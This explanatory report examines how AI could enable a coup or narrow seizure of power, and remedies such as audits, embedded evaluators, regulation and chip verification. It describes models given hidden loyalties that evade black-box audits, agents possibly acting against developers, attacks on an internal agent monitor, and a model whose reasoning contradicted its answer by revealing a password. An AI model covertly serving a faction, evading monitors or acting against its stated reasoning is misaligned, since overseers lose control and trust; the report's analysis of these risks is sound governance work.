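A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems loyal to him alone. Of the paths Davidson and colleagues describe, this one needs the least secrecy at the start. A government could buy robots and automate its ministries openly, and voters might welcome the savings. The leader would mainly have to hide that the systems obey him even when his orders break the law. Armed forces classify much about their weapons, so few people might be able to find out.

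The leaders of an AI company could give their models a hidden loyalty, so that the models behave normally but covertly act in those leaders' interests. An army or ministry might then install the models without knowing about the loyalty. This plan depends on secrecy, because no government would knowingly buy such a model. It also becomes more dangerous as models help train their successors, since the loyalty, like a flaw, might pass from one generation to the next.

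Senior people in a company or government could also keep the strongest models to themselves. If these models were far better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons research, the group could use them to gain power gradually until it was strong enough for a coup. Keeping its methods secret would help the group stay ahead. If it also hid what its models could do, others would not see a reason to prepare.

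Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already have a mild form of exclusive access, because they use models stronger than any the public can get. This is not evidence that anyone at either company plans to seize power, but a company's leaders can change their aims or be replaced by people with different ones, and whoever is in charge would still have the models. Automated research also reduces the number of employees who know what a company is doing. More than two dozen sources told Axios of their fears about unreleased models, and there might be far fewer people to speak up if AI did most of the research.

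A coup of this kind is probably not close. Robots cannot yet replace an army, and existing armies and nuclear states would try to stop a company from building one. A plotter would also have to trust his AI, and developers cannot yet ensure that their models are loyal to anyone. If his AI were not loyal, he might lose control of it along with everyone else. These obstacles are good reasons to think that AI on its own could not overthrow a major government today, but they apply less to a president or general who already commands an army and needs AI only to replace the people most likely to refuse orders.

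### Global coordination without narrow control

Bostrom distinguished the capture of the future by a small group from a singleton, which is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level that can settle the major disputes between its members. A singleton could express the wishes of many people or serve the narrow interests of a few. Someone who fears a takeover by a small group can therefore still favour a singleton, and need not conclude that nobody should ever hold authority over the whole world.

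| | Many people share control | A small group has control |
|---|---|---|
| One agency at the highest level | A world federation that answers to the public | One ruler or company governs the world through AI |
| Several independent powers | Democracies with no authority above them | Several dictatorships, each backed by its own AI |

Several rival regimes could each use AI to rule without their people's consent (the bottom right cell), so preventing a single winner is not enough.

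Bostrom's case for a singleton is that some dangers may be unmanageable without one. If advances in biology made it cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, while protection remained prohibitively expensive, he would expect someone in a world of many independent powers to release it eventually, by accident, in a war, as blackmail or out of a wish to destroy the world. He also worried about AI workers whose welfare might matter morally. Competing owners would have reason to keep copying them until another copy earned only what it cost to run, and a country that protected them might lose the work to one that did not.

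The distinction is easier to define than to maintain. An agency able to stop every dangerous project in the world would have the surveillance and force that a usurper would want. If AI ran that surveillance, the agency could stay broadly representative for decades and then come under the control of whoever seized its systems. Supporters of global coordination therefore still have to explain how to prevent capture, while supporters of many independent powers have to explain how those powers would keep the cheapest weapons out of use.

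### Openness as a check on power

In 2015, OpenAI's founders proposed openness as a way to prevent one group from controlling advanced AI. In an interview quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that if everyone had AI, no single person or small group could have "AI superpower", and that many AIs were probably better than a small number. Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, and feared a single entity a million times more powerful than any human.

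In July 2026, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, published *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepted that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but argued that a few companies were coming to decide, in the name of safety, who could work at the frontier and which research they could do. He cited an Anthropic policy that could make some of its product's answers worse, without telling the user, when someone seemed to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

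Konwinski compared AI with the early internet, which telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to close. Vint Cerf's protocols and Tim Berners-Lee's web let anyone build on it without permission. But Konwinski did not want openness regardless of the consequences. He proposed a research commons, in which scientists from universities and industry would share enough chips, money and advanced models to work at the frontier without joining a private company.

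Open weights weaken exclusive access. If anyone can download a model about four months behind the best closed ones, a group that monopolises the frontier is only a few months ahead of everyone else. The four-month estimate compares released models, though, and a group planning a coup would rely on an internal one, which could be further ahead. Even a lead of a few months could be enough if AI research had become very fast.

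**Computing power.** A model's weights are of little use without chips to run it on. If a company can run a million copies of a model, opponents with the same weights but 1% of the chips can run only ten thousand. Amodei argued on X in August 2026 that open weights help somewhat but mainly shift power towards whoever has the most chips, which he thought would be roughly the same leading companies and perhaps their hardware suppliers. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he runs a closed company that competes with open models, but Konwinski also admits that a research commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. Konwinski hopes that scarcity would lead it to ideas they had overlooked.

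Bostrom thought this shift from algorithms to chips might be an advantage. One laboratory could more easily make a secret breakthrough than buy up most of the world's computing power. Chips are spread fairly widely, and governments have some control over them. Openness would therefore favour those who already have wealth and political power, rather than a small group that happened to have the right idea. Whether that is better depends on how much one trusts the existing powers, some of which are dictatorships.

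Openness could also help a small group win. Suppose that powerful AI needs three more discoveries, and that a large laboratory makes them ten times as fast as a small one. If both work in secret, each must make all three itself, and the small laboratory finishes first only about 0.7% of the time. If they publish the first two, they compete only for the third, and the small laboratory's chance rises to 9%. With ten small laboratories instead of one, the chance that one of them makes the last discovery first is 50%. Bostrom expected this effect to matter if the world already had enough chips and lacked only a final idea.

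Musk's argument works best if people can use their own AI to defend themselves against other people's. This defence would fail against the microbe in Bostrom's example, because giving more people the means to make such a microbe would not give anyone a way to stop it. Since defenders can patch software faster than they can find a remedy for a new disease, someone could reasonably support open models for defending against hacking and oppose the release of a model that could help design a pathogen, though in practice one model may do both.

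Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Laboratories that share code may build systems with the same flaw, so the AIs meant to restrain a dangerous one could fail in the same way. Even if the AIs stayed balanced for a time, he thought people would be like small principalities in 17th-century Europe, which could only hope to pick the winning side among stronger states.

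### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

Rules meant to make AI safer could also concentrate power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control risks. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, responded in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that such rules would entrench Anthropic, because only rich companies could afford the tests and a ten-person start-up could not staff a compliance department. If the rules also held back open models, their users would have to rent models from a company like Anthropic. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where a dominant company shapes rules to protect itself.

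Amodei answered the general charge in his August post, a reply to the investor Gavin Baker. He rejected what he called a "false choice" between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that good institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He noted that SB 53, a California law Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also wanted stricter tests for the best models than for those catching up, and said that limiting the pace of only the best models would hurt the leading laboratories and help their challengers, including developers of open-weight models.

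The exemption is a good answer to Miller's example of the ten-person start-up. It works less well for companies large enough to threaten Anthropic, because they would have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic without its experience of them.

In September Amodei proposed that companies put outside evaluators in their offices, that those in democratic countries agree on safety standards and a slower pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the whole plan benefited Anthropic. He thought Amodei sincere and agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and already had the testing and auditing practices it wanted the government to impose on others. He expected it to drop any proposal that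 got in its way. He added that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

Karpf objects to the industry writing its own rules at all, so exempting small companies does not answer his objection. He would rather have existing authorities such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent without government force behind them.

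Amodei's statements leave some doubt about who would gain from pacing. In August he said it would hurt the frontier laboratories' business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay Karpf was criticising, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true if the leading laboratories all slow down together, so that none loses ground to another, while smaller companies catch up. But if the smaller companies also had to slow down once they got close, the leaders would keep their positions.

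Amodei said on a podcast in February that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI companies, which he said had happened almost by accident (Fortune, 2026). The rules are better judged by which companies they cover, who enforces them and whether challengers can meet them than by his sincerity or commercial interest. Secrecy makes them harder to judge, because if only the leading companies can see how dangerous their internal models are, legislators have to rely on those companies for the evidence that justifies the rules.

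### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A state can misuse AI as easily as a company can, and it already has an army and police. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed which of them should decide how the government uses a model.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Both uses could increase the danger of a coup, because a government would need far fewer people to watch the population and use force against it.

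On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them and would never have "any veto power" over his department. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or to use a law that could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Three days later, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

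Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside the designation made under a law that covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a law that applies to any supplier that might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that this could include training Claude not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the law depended on what the company did and "not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.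 They found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's opinions.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors against ordinary contractors (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major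 cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. This designation does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument about democracy. The day after the California ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, wrote that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, so a company that could veto military operations would hold the kind of unaccountable power that worries Davidson and colleagues.

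Anthropic did not have that much power, however. Its limits on the Pentagon's use were only contractual. The company could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the Pentagon used its models, so it might never have learned of a secret violation. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The case shows that one company's contract is a weak check on a government, especially when other companies will sell without the same limits. A law passed by Congress would bind every supplier and would not depend on one executive's judgement.

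### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals for preventing a takeover work against different paths to one, and none is sufficient by itself.

| Remedy | Works best against | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Divided control | One leader's orders | Several bodies with separate interests |
| Published rules for how models behave | AI systems that serve a leader above the law | Evidence that deployed models follow the rules |
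| Audits for hidden loyalties | Models that covertly serve someone | Access to training data and records |
| Shared access | A monopoly on the strongest models | Enough chips for the recipients |

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's models had a hidden loyalty, those models would control only part of an army or ministry. But the Pentagon case shows that a government with several suppliers can replace any that sets limits. Protection against a government therefore also has to come from inside the state, for example through a rule that officials from more than one branch must approve changes to a military AI system's instructions.

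A company that publishes rules against helping anyone seize power gives its staff and customers a standard to hold it to. Published rules can also make hidden changes riskier, since an employee who finds different instructions has clear evidence that something is wrong. But the rules must cover the internal and government versions of a model, which may differ from the public one. A rule that models should obey the law clearly applies to an illegal order to fire on protesters, but it offers less protection if a leader first changes the law or if existing law doesn't cover what AI can do. In the United States, the ruling in Washington means that a company that trains a model to refuse certain government orders might risk a designation like Anthropic's.

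Audits are the most direct response to hidden loyalties, but a clean result may mean little. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside tests of a finished model rarely detected a loyalty they had planted, but checks of the training data did reveal it. An auditor might start with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden loyalty. If the audit would catch only 5% of such models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 9.5%. If it would catch 80%, the suspicion falls to about 2%. Lamerton and Roger used models much smaller than frontier models, so detection rates at the frontier may differ. Their results still suggest that auditors need to see training data, which most companies keep secret. A company can show the data to an auditor without publishing it.

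Shared access would give several independent groups the strongest models, so they could spot a bid for power and defend against it. Davidson and colleagues favour sharing with multiple stakeholders, which could include legislatures, courts, rival companies and safety researchers. But if the company chooses the recipients, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, it can leave out its critics or cut them off later. Konwinski objects to this dependence on permission. A law could guarantee access for a legislature's own experts, along with the chips they need to use it. The experts would still have to know whether the company was keeping a stronger model for itself.

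## Outside inspectors who see what rivals and the public cannot

A developer can keep its research private and still show that it is not hiding a stronger model, by letting an outside inspector who agrees to keep the technical details confidential examine its internal models and records. The inspector then tells everyone else whether the developer is keeping its promises. Governments have tried similar arrangements for weapons, and have often failed to agree on how much the inspectors may see.

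### How much inspection both sides can accept

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an arms race costs all of them money. They concluded that the main obstacle is monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses to an enemy.

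An arms control deal needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but no more than the inspected side can safely allow. Any level that meets both conditions will do. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected side can safely allow, no level is acceptable, and the two sides cannot make a deal that both would prefer to a race.

An AI developer mainly fears losing its lead. Suppose several developers agree to limit their training, and one that violates the agreement gains three months on its rivals if nobody notices but loses three months if somebody does. Cheating then sets a developer back, on average, once the chance of detection passes 50%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth a month's lead to each developer. None will then accept an inspection that would reduce its lead by more than a month.

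| What the inspector sees | Chance of detecting a violation | Lead lost if a rival inspects | Lead lost if an intermediary leaks a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | 10% | None | None |
| Finished models | 30% | 0.5 months | 0.1 months |
| Training records and internal models | 60% | 2 months | 0.5 months |
| Everything an employee sees | 85% | 4 months | 1 month |

Developers would let a rival see only published reports and finished models, which is too little to deter cheating. If an intermediary inspected instead and leaked a quarter of what the rival would have learned, developers could accept either of the deeper inspections. If it leaked more than half, they would refuse both.

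The intermediary must also report what it finds. If it kept quiet about a third of violations to stay on good terms with the developer, the chance of exposure would fall to 40% with access to training records and 57% with full access. Only full access would then deter cheating.

Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, shows that leaks by an intermediary can give a government reason to keep inspectors out. In the 1990s United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The Iraqi government already suspected the inspectors of spying, and after the reports it had little reason to let them back in.

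### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside reviewers have gained access to AI companies in stages. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

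Reviews like these cover a short period or a single document. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who would have lasting access much like an employee's. He wrote in his essay that they should verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Access during training matters because a company may use a model heavily before releasing it. METR had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that companies need not share everything about such models but should disclose how they decide whether to build larger ones and how they handle dangerous abilities.

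On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment.

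Anthropic chose METR, but METR accepts no payment from AI companies. Donors fund it, and METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August. AI companies do give METR free use of their models for its research, so Anthropic could withdraw that access even though it cannot cut METR's budget.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from outside evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that the company fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Some of these details could matter for safety, since a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

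The six evaluators may not pass confidential material to METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. They can publish their findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Amodei's list of tasks for embedded evaluators includes no authority to halt a training run or a release. An evaluator who saw the company take a reckless step could warn its managers and then the public. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but governments appoint those supervisors and can force a bank to change course. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

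Other evaluators will get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic plans. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

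### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment required, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

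Each organisation has a limited assignment. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The table compares the terms for Apollo and Transluce with METR's at Anthropic.

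| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Staff it can question | Staff in general | Staff OpenAI has approved | Staff OpenAI has approved |
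| Publication | No company veto, narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential evidence | Nothing about models used only internally |

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. They also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This gap is serious because, before the attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs that OpenAI's leaders did not know about.

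Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. OpenAI said no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. A company might reasonably begin with short pilots to learn how to protect its secrets. But Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, said he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondered why they had to, given Altman's public promise.

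OpenAI fired Balesni and two other researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and see the November terms as a retreat. Their dismissal gives them a grievance against OpenAI. It may also discourage other employees from speaking freely to assessors, whether or not it was justified.

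### A conclusion without its evidence

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

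Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

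McCandlish's reason is good if the evidence showed which methods had worked, because publishing it would have intensified the race that worried METR. Even so, METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with the company's private data and told the public that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic let METR publish this finding two weeks before the company sold shares to the public.

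Redactions mattered far less in METR's review of four companies earlier in the year, which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Rivals can probably learn little about building a better model from a record of an agent misbehaving, but they may learn a great deal from a record of what makes research faster. Inspectors can therefore support a claim about misconduct with evidence more easily than a claim about research speed.

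The acceleration study began before Anthropic set up its embedded programme, and the study's terms let the company redact anything that was not public. The October terms are stricter, but Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, so it might still redact much of the same evidence.

### The White House Accord

The accord that President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a one-page statement subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the commitments at length. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

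- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

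The outside auditor therefore reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish what the auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord does not name a common auditor or a standard testing method. Each company can choose its assessor and decide what the assessor sees. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

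The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors in November, and critics can now compare each signatory's conduct with a text its leader signed. But a company can satisfy the accord with much less than Altman promised, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention his pledge. The signatories also left open the possibility of legislation, writing that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time.

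### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office can learn about models the public has never seen, but the developers write the summaries, and the law does not require an independent auditor to check them.

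The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power to investigate directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require access to the model and its source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Officials must protect trade secrets. These powers apply to models on the European market, so the Commission has less authority over a model that an American company uses only internally.

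Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, unless a company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

Illinois has gone further on audits. From January 2028, its SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers will still choose their own auditors.

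Bills in Congress would give the government a more direct role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

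| Rule | Who inspects | Can it stop a model? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An assessor the company chooses | No | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody independent; the state receives reports | No | In force |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Yes, on the European market | In force |
| Illinois' SB 315 | An auditor the company hires | No | Audits begin in 2028 |
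| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | Discussion draft |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that federal legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. If the law required embedded evaluators, a company could not send them home after a bad report. Government evaluators could also draw on classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons, advantages that OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says no private company can match. But they would answer to an administration that has been fighting Anthropic in court, and a government could use what they learned to pressure a company it disliked.

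### Checking chips between rival states

The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's evaluators read their companies' code. In September they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but each government would choose what to tell the other. To verify a limit on AI development, they would need checks that reveal much less than an embedded evaluator sees.

Inspecting computer chips is promising because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and check that they stay there, without learning anything about the models.

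Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this without taking a copy of the model. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint that identifies the weights it was working on without revealing them. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to show which declared run each fingerprint came from. They would then repeat small parts of those runs, on computers both sides trusted, to confirm that the records were genuine.

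Random checks can be efficient. If a forbidden run occupies 1% of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the run takes place on undeclared chips, inspectors will miss it however many declared chips they examine. They would have to find the hidden data centre by tracing chip sales and electricity use, or hear of it from spies or whistleblowers. Better algorithms will make the search harder by reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs.

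By the end of 2025 Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from how long signals take to reach Nvidia's servers, but verifying a training run is much harder. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually combine these to verify an agreement, but warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. A state could not safely rely on them for an agreement signed today.

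Technical protection is already useful on a smaller scale. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, ran a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test questions. Hiding the questions prevents a company from training its model to pass them. Google DeepMind staff expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for governments, whose questions might contain secrets.

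### Inspectors who depend on the inspected

Every voluntary inspector needs the company's goodwill to continue. In May METR published a critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, but five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This is encouraging, but the review did not delay a product, and a company might react differently to a finding that could cost it billions of dollars.

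Companies can also favour assessors with other reasons to please them. Faculty, one of Anthropic's planned evaluators, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's standard that evaluators should not depend on it financially. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became an assessor. Critics of private auditing cite similar conflicts of interest among accountants and want governments to do the auditing. However, Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, whose chief executive has been a prominent critic of closed safety work.

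In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Small teams can still find important faults. This autumn one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

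The shortage also means that METR now works with most of the leading American developers. If it overlooks a type of danger at one company, it will probably overlook it at the others. Holding secrets from several companies makes it an attractive target for spies. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, but it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Keeping each company's information with a separate team, as METR does for Anthropic, limits the harm from a careless employee but may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

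Undisclosed projects are the hardest problem, because an evaluator cannot assess a model it doesn't know exists. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic told METR about three recent internal models for its acceleration study, calling them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR understood that the company used different names internally. There is no evidence that Anthropic hid a fourth model, but METR's report could not have covered a hidden model.

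Records of how much computing power a company used would help evaluators look for such projects. If a company's chips ran for 100 million hours and its declared work accounted for only 70 million, an evaluator could ask what the other 30 million were used for. Employees are another source, provided they can talk to evaluators in private. If someone at OpenAI who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

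## What competing developers can tell one another

Developers can also share information directly, without an inspector. A company can use a rival's incident report to check its own systems for the same fault, but it learns little from the report about building a stronger model. If it reads about the rival's training method, however, it can build a stronger model and may learn nothing about controlling it.

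| What a developer shares | What rivals can do with it | Likely effect on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Look for the same fault at home | Lower |
| Results of tests on a rival's model | Fix faults their own tests missed | Lower |
| Safety techniques | Make their models safer, and sometimes more useful | Usually lower, but may encourage a risky release |
| Measures of progress | Judge how far ahead or behind they are | Could go either way |
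| Training methods | Build stronger models | Usually higher, because the leader has less time for precautions |

### Testing one another's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. Both companies published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

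Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models were already on sale, and each company used the other's public API. Each also relaxed some filters on its own models that would have blocked the tests.

Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, but OpenAI could read some of Claude's. In one case, Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that a user was trying to trick it into revealing a password and that it would not reveal it, then printed the password in its answer. Someone who saw only the answer would have concluded that the model had not detected the trick.

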